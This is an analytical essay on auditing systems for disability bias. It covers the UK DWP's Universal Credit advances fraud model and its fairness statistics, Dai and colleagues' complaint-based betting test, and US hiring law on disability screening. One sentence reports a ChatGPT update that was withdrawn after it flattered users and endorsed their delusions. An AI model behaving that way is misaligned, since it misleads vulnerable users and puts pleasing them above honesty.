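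Writing style could also affect a model's response even if the model infers nothing about the user. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of non-native English, models tended to match the organisation and vocabulary of the prompt, so people who wrote less fluently got less fluent text back. A dyslexic person who asks for help with an email might have the same problem, though nobody appears to have checked. Autistic writing may provide weaker cues of this kind. In the Reddit posts that Chambers and Kelley studied, sentence length varied about as much in the likely-autistic group as in the other group.

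To test for disability, an evaluator could ask disabled and non-disabled people to donate ordinary conversations and then follow Kearney's procedure. The evaluator would know who was disabled, but the model would receive only the conversation. Matched conversations would need fewer people, but their cues are hard to choose because many are also real needs. A user who mentions noise-cancelling headphones, for example, has given a reason to avoid a loud bar. If mentioning a love of train timetables made a model more likely to recommend staying at home, its advice would be based on a guess about who the user is. An evaluator who invented that detail would also be relying on a stereotype, so it would be better to take the cues from the donated conversations.

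## Monitoring a British benefit-fraud model without disability records

Tests with invented users can show how a system reacts to a stated condition, but not how often it makes mistakes about real disabled people in daily use. Monitoring outcomes can measure those mistakes if the evaluator knows who is disabled. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits, monitors a machine-learning model that looks for fraud in requests for early payments. The DWP asks claimants about disability, but too few of the people the model flagged had answered for the DWP to use the data.

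### The model and the caseworkers

Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment, and those who need money sooner can ask for an advance, which they repay later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its published fairness assessment of the fraud model. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how the model has worked since May 2022.

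1. The model gives each request a score for the probability of fraud, based on the outcomes of past requests. Age is the only input that is a protected characteristic, meaning one of the nine attributes, disability among them, that the Equality Act 2010 covers.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker. Caseworkers also get some randomly chosen requests. They see no scores and do not know which requests the model referred.
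3. The caseworker examines the evidence, which may include extra documents from the claimant, and approves or refuses the advance.
4. The decision goes back into the data that the department uses to retrain the model.

When a caseworker approves a request that the model referred, the median delay is one day. If the caseworker refuses it, the claimant can appeal or ask again.

The department keeps the number of referrals secret, but its figures by age put an upper limit on it. The model was 49.24 times as likely to refer a request from someone aged 66 or over as one from someone aged 35 to 44. It cannot have referred more than 100% of the older group's requests, so it referred at most 2% of the younger group's. By the same reasoning, it referred less than 6% of requests from every other age group. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the department's most senior official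 told MPs that caseworkers had refused about 7,000 of the referred requests over three years, saving less than £5 million.

### Too few answers about disability

In February 2024 the department compared how the model treated different groups. It later had to release the 11-page analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it covered, including disability, both in who was referred and in what caseworkers then decided. Redactions hide whether the model wrongly singled out disabled people more or less often than others. The department had expected a disparity for disability, which it linked to higher benefit payments, and said it had no immediate concerns about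 unfair treatment.

The July 2025 assessment explains its methods and gives figures, but of the characteristics it measures, the department counts only age as protected. The department can calculate age from the date of birth on every claim. For disability it relies on optional equality questions, and it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had done so. The department did not publish the share.

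Such a threshold makes sense because non-response bias could push the measured disparity in either direction when many people do not answer. A fixed rule also prevents officials from looking at the results before deciding whether the data are good enough to publish.

But a response rate does not measure non-response bias, and the 70% threshold is arbitrary. Suppose 69% of the flagged people answered, and a quarter of those said they were disabled. The disabled share of the flagged group would be 17% if none of the non-respondents were disabled, and 48% if all of them were. With a response rate of 71%, the range would be 18% to 47%. The department would discard the first set of answers and analyse the second, although they are almost equally informative. It could instead publish the range at any response rate.

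How much the gaps matter depends on why people did not answer, and fraud may be one reason. Neil Couling, a senior official, told a hearing in December 2025 that advances fraud often involves stolen identities, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Somebody using a stolen identity has little reason to fill in an optional questionnaire. The department could therefore calculate the response rate separately for flagged people whose requests caseworkers approved. The model probably flagged these people by mistake, and more than 70% of them may have answered.

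### Reported illness as a stand-in

The department also analysed three characteristics that it does not count as protected: nationality (which the Equality Act covers under race), whether the claim came from a couple, and whether the claimant had reported an illness. The illness data comes from a question in the claim, "Do you have any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions?" DWP said the answers could not be used as a proxy for disability because they include illnesses outside the Act's definition, which requires a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities.

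Its caution is reasonable, because someone with a broken wrist could truthfully answer yes, and a fraudster could falsely answer yes in the hope of getting the higher payments that some ill people receive. Critics have nevertheless read the results as evidence about disability. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a summary by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch of its own investigation, describes reported illness as a proxy for disability.

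The department seems too strict in concluding that nothing can be learned about disabled people from the answers. A question this broad should identify most of them, as a similar one did in Hall and colleagues' research. An evaluator can allow for the people it wrongly includes. The model was 0.37 times as likely to refer a request from someone who had reported an illness as one from someone who had not.

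Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 requests come from people who report an illness, that 1,800 of these people meet the legal definition of disability, and that every disabled claimant reports an illness. If the model refers 2% of the other 7,000 requests, or 140, it then refers 0.74% of the 3,000, or about 22. At worst, all 22 are from disabled people, whose referral rate is 22 / 1,800 = 1.2%. The rate for the 8,200 non-disabled people is 140 / 8,200 = 1.7%, so the model would still refer disabled people less often.

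With these invented numbers, the conclusion holds as long as about 46% of the people who report an illness are legally disabled. It would be weaker if many disabled claimants answered no, for example because they feared disclosure would complicate their claim. A small survey could check both conditions.

### Two readings of the same figures

The department compares groups by relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually the largest. It calculates this for the share of requests that the model refers and for the share of those referrals that caseworkers uphold by refusing the advance. If caseworkers are always right, the second share is the model's positive predictive value.

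| Group | Compared with | Referral | Referral upheld | Department's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |

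The department considers the outcome good when the two figures move in the same direction, because it takes this as a sign that the model refers a group's requests at a rate in line with the amount of fraud among them. For people who reported an illness, both figures are below 1, so the department called the result consistent and good.

This rule is a poor test of fairness because the share of referrals that caseworkers uphold measures fraud among flagged requests, not among all of a group's requests. Couples pass the test even though caseworkers uphold their referrals only a quarter as often as those of single people. Non-UK nationals fail it with referrals that are about as accurate as anyone else's.

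The model is more likely to be wrong when it refers somebody who has reported an illness than when it refers somebody else. But it refers people who have reported an illness much less often, so an evaluator has to combine the two figures to see which group is wrongly referred more often.

Let r be the share of other claimants' requests that the model refers, and q the share of those referrals that caseworkers uphold. Wrongful referrals then make up r(1 − q) of the other claimants' requests. Among people reporting an illness, the model refers 0.37r of requests and caseworkers uphold 0.55q of the referrals, so wrongful referrals make up 0.37r(1 − 0.55q). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

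0.37(1 − 0.55q) / (1 − q).

The same calculation works for couples, with single claimants as the comparison group.

| Share of comparison group's referrals upheld (q) | Wrongful referrals per request, illness reported | Wrongful referrals per request, couples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39 times as common | 0.90 times |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 79% | 1.00 | 3.20 |
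| 90% | 1.87 | 6.51 |

People who report an illness therefore have fewer wrongful referrals per request than everybody else, unless caseworkers uphold more than about 79% of everybody else's referrals. Couples have more than single claimants once caseworkers uphold over 21% of single claimants' referrals.

### Estimating the missing number

The fairness assessment does not give q, and neither does DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025. But the department compares the model with a random sample of requests, which gives some indication of q.

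The department sends caseworkers some requests the model scored as low risk, partly to find fraud the model missed. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests. The refusal rate is 2.9 times as high for requests the model referred as for the combined sample. If half of the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could not exceed 2, because that half alone would give the sample at least half the refusal rate of the model's referrals. The department presumably means that it took the same fraction of low-risk and high-risk requests, which would make the sample representative of all scored requests.

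On that assumption, a q of 79% would mean that caseworkers refuse about a quarter of randomly chosen requests as fraudulent. This is hard to believe, because the department estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, which is at most 7.5% of the money paid. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, caseworkers would uphold about 22% of referrals (2.9 × 7.5%), and wrongful referrals would be a little over 0.4 times as common among people who report an illness.

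The 22% is only a rough guide, because the cost estimate measures money instead of requests and leaves out fraud that the department stopped. But q would have to be more than three times as high to reverse the result for illness, so the department's favourable conclusion about this group is probably right, even though its rule does not establish it. For couples, the result reverses at a value of q so close to 22% that either conclusion could be right.

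If 7,000 refusals represent 22% of referrals, the model referred about 32,000 requests over three years, and about 25,000 of them were legitimate.

### When a refusal counts as proof of fraud

These calculations treat a caseworker's refusal as proof of fraud. The assessment does the same, since it defines a correct referral as one that ends in refusal. But a caseworker may also refuse an honest claimant who cannot produce the right documents, and people who are ill may find it harder to produce them.

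An invented example shows how such mistakes could hide a disparity. Suppose the model refers 100 requests from people who report an illness and 100 from other people. Caseworkers refuse all the fraudulent requests, 10 in the first group and 20 in the second. They also refuse nine honest requests in the first group and two in the second because documents are missing.

| | Illness reported | No illness reported | Ratio |
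|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Honest people refused | 9 | 2 | 4.50 |
| Referrals the department would call correct | 19 | 22 | 0.86 |

The model's referrals are half as accurate for people who report an illness as for other people, but the department would measure nearly equal accuracy for the two groups. If the department also uses these decisions as labels to retrain the model, the model may learn to treat traces of illness as signs of fraud.

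Hiding the scores from caseworkers reduces automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output, but it does not stop a caseworker from judging some people's evidence more harshly. The random sample helps keep the model from learning only from requests it selected, but caseworkers label that sample too.

Even badly biased labels are unlikely to change the conclusion about wrongful referrals. If every referral of a person reporting an illness were a mistake, the ratio would be 0.37 / (1 − q), or about 0.47 when q is 22%. Wrongful refusals are a more serious concern, because the claimants get no advance and the assessment counts each wrongful refusal as a success for the model. Requests from people who report an illness are about a fifth as likely as other requests to be referred and then refused (0.37 × 0.55 = 0.20), but the figures cannot show how many of these refusals are mistakes.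 Appeals and complaints would reveal some of the mistakes. A better check would be for a second caseworker to re-examine a random sample of refusals and help the claimants get the missing evidence.

The department could also fill the gap in its disability data without getting answers from every claimant. It could survey a random sample of flagged people whose requests caseworkers approved, and another of people whom the model did not flag. Suppose 10% of the first sample and 20% of the second are disabled. Because the model flags so few people, the second figure is close to the disabled share of all claimants. Disabled people would then be

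(10% / 20%) / (90% / 80%) = 0.44

times as likely as non-disabled people to face a wrongful referral. With 1,000 answers in each sample, the two percentages would have margins of error of about two points. A survey of this size could afford to follow up people who did not reply at first.

### The four-fifths rule

With around a million requests, even a trivial difference between groups can be statistically significant. The department therefore also applies the four-fifths rule, which US employment regulators devised for comparing hiring rates. It calls a disparity "notable" if the relative likelihood is below 0.80 or above 1.25. Claimants aged 25 to 34, for example, were 1.13 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, a difference that is statistically significant but not notable. Both figures for reported illness are notable.

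A weakness of the rule is that it can give different results for the same decisions, depending on which outcome the evaluator counts. If caseworkers uphold 22% of other people's referrals, they uphold about 12% of those for people who report an illness, and the ratio of 0.55 is notable under the rule. The corresponding shares of wrongful referrals are 78% and 88%, and their ratio of 1.13 is not notable.

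The rule also doesn't account for how much harm an outcome does. It applies the same threshold to a one-day delay and a refusal, and a median delay of one day gives little information about people who take a week to find a document because they are in hospital. Publishing the underlying rates, and the delays for people who report an illness, would be more informative than a label based on a ratio.

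### The critics and the department's defence

Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and be using this as an excuse. Trendall (2026) quotes this statement in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* and also reports that the Public Law Project questions whether such small savings justify the model. Big Brother Watch wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained disparities.

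Officials answer that detailed disclosure would help fraudsters and that a person makes every decision. At the December 2025 hearing, Couling added that fairness analysis can mislead. He said a fraudster who claims to be disabled can get more money, so a model that catches such people will appear to target disabled claimants. In his view, the model should be judged on whether it is better at finding fraudsters than at catching legitimate claimants. He had therefore renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment".

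Couling is right that a high referral rate does not prove unfairness. But his example does not match the department's own figures, in which the model is less likely to refer people who report an illness, and caseworkers uphold fewer of those referrals. Average effectiveness also does not show whom the mistakes affect, because the model can do three times as well as random checks overall and still be wrong about nearly every couple it refers.

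Amnesty's criticism is only partly justified, since the answers on illness allow a rough test. It is stronger as a criticism of how the department collects data. Officials decide which questions to ask and how hard to pursue the answers, so they cannot treat a shortage of answers as outside their control.

Concern for disabled claimants alone looks like a weak reason to switch the model off. Before the department adopted the model and other data checks, it required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Many disabled people would find an appointment harder than a small risk of a one-day delay. The low savings are a better reason, but the department could not give auditors a separate figure for the model's cost, so nobody can say whether it saves more than it costs.

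### Developments since the 2025 assessment

The department promised in July 2025 to retrain the model because of the disparities by age and nationality. Couling told MPs in December 2025 that the work was under way. In April 2026 Trendall reported that details would appear in an effectiveness assessment later in the year. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published on 3 September, is about that assessment. The figures for reported illness used here cover the year to March 2025, so they may not describe the model now in use.

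In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. According to its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), officials showed the IMA classified information that assured it the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. Leaving out those factors doesn't rule out a disparity, and the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals.

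In October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. A full answer might have supplied a close estimate of q. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the minister's reply that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The reply listed other measures against fraud but gave none of the rates Spencer had asked for. The minister appears to have been distinguishing a fraud investigation from a caseworker's check.

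The department is now testing another AI model, which would select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff would still make the decisions. Claimants have to do more for these reviews than for a check on an advance, because they must supply evidence and attend an interview. One man told Big Brother Watch that his review had caused serious "psychological strain". The National Audit Office found that staff can pause a review if the claimant is in hospital, and sometimes phone claimants first if worried about their welfare.

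The department could also use the reviews to collect better disability data before the new model comes into wide use. It already picks some claims for review at random, which provides a comparison group. It could invite everyone in that group, and a sample of the people the model selects, to answer a confidential survey about disability once their review is over. Asking during the interview would be easier, but people may be reluctant to discuss a disability with somebody who is checking their benefits.

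## Finding harmed groups from individual complaints

An agency that monitors its own system, as the DWP does, also decides what to count and what to publish. An outsider can instead invite people to report harm. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting such reports about one system and checking, as each one arrives, whether any group is overrepresented. The evaluator doesn't need access to the system's decisions, but must know which groups each reporter belongs to and what share of the system's users each group makes up.

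### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Suppose a system has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are disabled. It receives 100 reports of harm, 30 of them from disabled users. Disabled people make up 10% of users but file 30% of reports, three times their share of users. They may suffer more harm than other users, or they may report it more readily.

Let p be the group's share of users and s its share of reports. The evaluator chooses a threshold, β, and tests for evidence that s is greater than βp. The main result lets the evaluator draw a conclusion about harm from such a finding.

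1. The over-representation, s/p, equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Here disabled users file 30 reports per 1,000 people, and users as a whole file 10.
2. A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm. If h is the rate of harm among all users, ρ is their number of reports per harm, and h_G and ρ_G are the same figures for the group, then s/p = (h_G × ρ_G) / (h × ρ).
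3. The ratio h_G/h is the group's relative risk, meaning how common harm is in the group compared with the average. Rearranging gives relative risk = (s/p) / (ρ_G/ρ).
4. If s/p is at least β, and the group reports at most b times as readily per harm as the average, the relative risk is at least β/b.

Dai and colleagues give the example of b = 1.25 and β = 1.75. A group that passes this threshold suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user.

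The evaluator cannot determine b from the reports alone, so they have to assume it or estimate it from other data. Reports per harm also include unfounded reports, so b should be higher for a group that files many of them.

### Checking after every report

An evaluator who wants to catch harm early will test the data repeatedly as they come in. With an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, testing at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%, and testing forever makes one certain. Testing many groups adds more false alarms, as does testing many conditions with recruited panels.

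Dai and colleagues try three tests that allow for both problems. The one they favour works like a series of bets. For each group, the evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly βp. With p = 10% and β = 1.75, that share is 17.5%, so a winning bet returns 1/0.175, or about 5.7 times the stake. If the evaluator always stakes 8.75% of the money, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1 − 0.0875 + 0.0875/0.175 = 1.41, and any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.0875 = 0.91.

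If the group's true share of reports is 17.5% or less, the money does not grow on average. In that case, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the dollar *ever* grows to $20 is at most one in 20, however often the evaluator checks. To test 100 groups with the same overall risk of a false alarm, the evaluator flags a group only when its dollar has grown to $2,000.

This correction requires fewer extra reports than one might expect, because the money grows exponentially. If 30% of reports come from the group, the dollar typically reaches $20 after about 76 reports and $2,000 after about 192. Small groups require many more reports. If a group makes up 1% of users and files 3% of reports, its over-representation is also 3, but with the stake reduced in proportion, to 0.875% of the money, the dollar takes about 865 reports to reach $20. An evaluator will therefore learn about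 disabled people in general long before learning about people with a rare condition.

### Young men and a vaccine side effect

In the first experiment, Dai and colleagues used real reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They took the reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. They replayed these in order of arrival and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The table shows how many reports each test needed with β = 2, and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm.

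| Test | Men aged 18 to 29 | Males aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of reports, approximate threshold | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Count of reports, exact threshold | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |

All three tests found the men first, probably because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. Raising β to 3 increased the number of reports to 70–111 for the men and 302–612 for the boys. Later medical studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

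Dai and colleagues already knew to look at myocarditis when they ran the experiment, though they point out that doctors' case studies in early 2021 could have given an evaluator the same idea. They chose β = 2 only to detect whether a group's reports included some real cases, assuming that no group files unfounded reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. To conclude that young men had a higher risk than average, an evaluator would need the other assumption, about b. With b = 1.25, a flag at β = 2 implies a relative risk of at least 1.6.

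### Simulated complaints about mortgages

In their second experiment, Dai and colleagues combined real mortgage decisions from 2019 at three large US lenders with simulated complaints. They counted applicants as harmed if they were refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The Markup, a news organisation, had earlier found racial disparities in such data. Dai and colleagues tested 115 combinations of race, sex and age under three assumptions about which refused applicants complain, and repeated each test 100 times with the complaints in random order. The averages for the betting test are below.

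| Who complains most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups it flagged did have more refusals of this kind, even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. Dai and colleagues do not name those groups, so a reader cannot compare them with The Markup's findings. A refusal despite a healthy debt ratio is not always unfair, since the lender may have had another reason.

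In the second and third simulations, the group that complained most readily made 2.3 and 2.7 times as many complaints per harm as the average. With β = 1.8, this lowers the guaranteed relative risk to only 0.78 and 0.67. The betting test still did well, beating these guarantees, probably because few groups were so extreme. The approximate test was less reliable. With β = 1.6 and most complaints coming from people with weak finances, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

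### How many users are disabled?

The evaluator can often count the users in each age and sex group easily. For disability, the result may depend on the population share. Suppose disabled people file 30% of a very large number of reports, and b is 1.25.

| Disabled share of users | Over-representation | Guaranteed relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 15% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
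| 24% | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 26% | 1.15 | 0.92 |

The first and last rows use two counts of disability among the same US adults, differing only in the survey questions. With the first count, the evaluator can report that harm is at least 2.4 times as common among disabled users as among users in general. With the second, the evaluator can't tell whether harm is more or less common among disabled users than average. More reports would not help, because the uncertainty is about how many users are disabled.

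The complaint form and the population survey therefore have to use the same question about disability. Suppose disabled people suffer no extra harm and report harm as readily as everyone else, but the form uses a broad definition that covers 26% of people and the evaluator takes the population share from a survey with a narrow definition that covers 10%. Disabled people would appear over-represented by a factor of 2.6, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that their relative risk is at least 2.1.

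A broad definition also makes harm harder to detect, because the test compares the group with the average user, and a larger group has more influence on that average. If disabled people face twice the risk of other users and report equally readily, their over-representation is 1.82 when they are 10% of users and 1.59 when they are 26%. With β = 1.75, the test would eventually flag the smaller group but would be very unlikely ever to flag the larger one.

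### People who do not report

The evaluator can learn who is disabled only if the form asks, and some people will decline to answer. Suppose that of 100 people who submit reports, 30 say they are disabled, 50 say they are not and 20 decline. Leaving out the 20 would put the disabled share at 37.5%. Counting them as non-disabled gives 30%, the lowest figure the answers allow. If disabled people are still flagged as a harmed group at 30%, the flag does not depend on guessing how many of the 20 are disabled.

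Other people never file a report. MDDUS's *Older patients use NHS more but complain less* describes an August 2022 survey for England's health service ombudsman, in which 33% of people in urban areas and 21% in rural areas said they would have been willing to complain about the NHS during the pandemic. In the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Research on barriers to complaining*, the most common reasons for not complaining included a belief that nothing would change (45%) and a fear of worse service afterwards (28%). That fear may be stronger among disabled people who depend on a service every day.

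A flag is still valid when a group under-reports, because b is only an upper limit on how readily the group reports. But under-reporting can hide a disparity. If a group reports two-thirds as readily as the average, it has to suffer 1.5 times the average harm before its share of reports matches its share of users. The absence of a flag is therefore poor evidence that a system is fair.

An inaccessible complaint form is especially damaging because the barrier that causes the harm can also stop people from reporting it. Suppose a website fails 200 of its 1,000 disabled users and 900 of its 9,000 other users, and one in ten of the people it fails would report the problem. Disabled people would file 20 of the 110 reports, 1.8 times their share of users. If half of those 20 people cannot use the form, disabled people file 10 of 100 reports, which matches their share of users, so the data no longer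 show the disparity. Accepting reports by phone, or through a relative or an advice centre, would recover some of the missing cases.

Publicity also increases reporting, but it can undermine the assumption about b. If a disability charity tells its members about the form and disabled users become twice as likely as others to report a given harm, their over-representation will be 1.82 even if the system treats everybody alike. An evaluator who kept b at 1.25 and β at 1.75 would wrongly conclude that disabled users suffer at least 40% more harm than average. Such publicity is still worthwhile, but the evaluator should raise b and accept a weaker conclusion.

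The test requires less of reporters than a discrimination claim does, because they do not need to know why the system failed them. An autistic student whose work is wrongly flagged by an AI detector can report the error and mention their autism without suspecting a connection, and the test can find one if enough others do the same. Reporters must still know that something went wrong. A job applicant whom a model ranks too low gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, so they would probably have nothing to report.

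When people notice a harm, their reports are most useful if the harm is rare. If it affects one user in 1,000, a random survey of 1,000 users would find about one case, while a reporting system could gather hundreds.

### Combinations nobody suspected

The evaluator chooses which attributes to ask about and tests every combination, without first having to guess who is harmed, as most fairness tests require. If a form asks about ten conditions, each combination either requires, excludes or ignores each condition, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups. In the betting test, testing all of them takes only about 4.7 times as many reports as testing one group with the same size and over-representation. Groups can also be defined by things other than conditions. Dai and colleagues mention the batch of a medicine, and the equivalent for an AI system might be a software version or a screen reader. If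 the form recorded both, the evaluator could discover that an update had broken the system for blind users with one screen reader.

Finding the population share of every combination is harder. For the vaccine test, Dai and colleagues multiplied the share of people in each age group by the share of each sex. For conditions that often occur together, this method would underestimate how many people have both. Suppose 2% of users are autistic, 5% have ADHD, and 30% of the autistic users also have ADHD. Multiplying gives 0.1% as the share with both, but the true share is 0.6%. People with both conditions would seem over-represented by a factor of 6 even if the system treated them like everybody else. The evaluator needs survey data on all the conditions from the same people, with a sample large enough to count the rare combinations.

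The method also can't find a group defined by something the form doesn't ask about. Descriptions in people's own words could fill part of that gap. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, used software to sort doctors' comments on an AI system that writes notes of medical appointments. The largest cluster of safety problems concerned medication errors, such as wrong doses. The next largest concerned sleep medicine, and seems to have come mainly from one specialist who left many comments. Of 470 doctors, 415 left no comments and one left 151. Similarly, one persistent user with a rare disability could look like a harmed group unless each person is counted only once.

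### Complaint systems that exist

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Dai, Raji and colleagues write that they know of no public system in mainstream use that collects reports about an AI system and analyses them together in this way. Complaints on social media sometimes serve the same purpose informally. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after releasing it, after users complained online that it flattered them and endorsed delusions. A failure that affects only a small group, such as people who use switch controls, is much less likely to attract that attention. Social media posts can show trends, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a later study by Dai and others, uses them as evidence of the technology's effects on society. But few posts state whether the writer is disabled, and nobody knows what share of the people who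 might post are disabled.

Federal rules require US airlines to sort disability complaints by type of disability and type of problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Annual Report on Disability-Related Air Travel Complaints Received During Calendar Year 2023* (2026) counts 49,082 complaints, 51% of them about poor assistance for wheelchair users. The department doesn't know how many disabled people fly, so it assumed that 40% of disabled Americans do, which gives roughly 33 million. In the same report, it raised its estimate for 2022 from 26 million to 29.4 million, and that change alone lowers the year's complaint rate per disabled passenger by about 12%.

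These records cover only disability-related complaints, so they cannot show whether disabled passengers fare worse than others. An evaluator could still compare types of disability if a survey showed how many passengers have each, but the 13 categories in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Detailed Breakdown of Disability-Related Complaint Data* (2026) would limit the comparison. They separate paraplegic from quadriplegic passengers but have no category for autism or chronic illness. Airlines presumably file those complaints under "mentally impaired" or "other disability".

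In the European Union, Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to the responsible authority, which must take complaints into account in its supervision. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* handles complaints about systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, these systems include AI on very large platforms and most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities.

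The Commission requires complainants to give a country, a detailed description, and their identity and contact details, but it does not require them to say whether they are disabled. They must also allege a breach of the Act, which is harder than reporting a bad experience. Some disabled people will not want to describe their health under their own name. The AI Office could put optional questions about disability and assistive technology on a separate form that it stores without names. To use the answers in a test like Dai's, it would also need to ask a representative sample of each system's users the same questions.

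## Hiring tests when employers may not ask about disability

In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act generally forbid employers to ask about disability, or require a medical examination, before making a conditional job offer. Until then, employers may ask only whether an applicant can do the job, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) explains in a press release about a complaint it has filed. The ban protects applicants with conditions that an interviewer would not notice. It also means that an employer checking whether its screening software rejects disabled people more often usually has no record of who is disabled.

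An employer may still ask whether an applicant needs an adjustment to the hiring process, and after a conditional offer it may ask medical questions if it asks everybody entering the same kind of job. The answers provide little data for a fairness test. An employer that screens 1,000 people and makes 20 offers can ask those 20 medical questions, but the test also depends on how many of the other 980 are disabled.

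Federal contractors are the most useful exception, because regulations under Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act have required them to invite applicants to say on a standard form whether they have a disability. Applicants can answer yes or no or decline to answer, and the contractor must keep the answers confidential. In July 2025 the Department of Labor proposed abolishing the invitation, along with a goal that disabled people make up 7% of a contractor's workforce. An evaluator who plans to use these answers should check whether that change has taken effect.

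Mandatory bias audits can leave out disability. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to get an independent audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The auditor has to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by disability. An audit can therefore find no disparities even if nobody has ever tested how the tool treats disabled applicants.

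### The screen-out rule

The ADA also lets applicants challenge a test without group statistics. Employers may not use tests or other criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", or a class of disabled people, unless they show that the criterion is job-related and necessary for the business. Harm to one person can be enough under this rule, whereas a statistical disparate impact claim normally requires showing that a test rejects one group substantially more often than another.

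Suppose 58 of 100 disabled people and 540 of 900 others pass an online test. The pass rates are 58% and 60%, a ratio of 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold, so a statistical claim would almost certainly fail. But one of the 42 disabled people who failed may be a deaf woman who could not follow audio-only instructions. She can still bring a screen-out claim. The employer would have to show that the job requires what the test measured and that no reasonable accommodation, such as captions, would have solved the problem.

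The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) in the workplace. In its 2022 guidance on hiring software, it warned that the checks vendors run for race and sex are not enough for disability.

A case can rest on one applicant. In a 2025 complaint, the ACLU of Colorado alleged that the software company Intuit made a deaf, Indigenous employee use an AI-backed video interview platform from HireVue when she applied for a promotion, according to HR Dive, a trade news site. She had asked for human captioning to follow the instructions and questions. Both companies have denied the allegations.

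The screen-out rule cannot fully replace measurement, because one successful claim does not show how many other people the test excluded. The rule also depends on applicants knowing, or being able to find out, what excluded them.

### The complaint about Emotify

On 6 October 2026 the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. Their complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU says the test closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions and may screen out qualified people with those conditions. The complaint also criticises other Criteria products, including AI tools for video interviews and for watching candidates during tests. No authority has yet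 upheld these allegations, and Criteria does not appear to have replied publicly.

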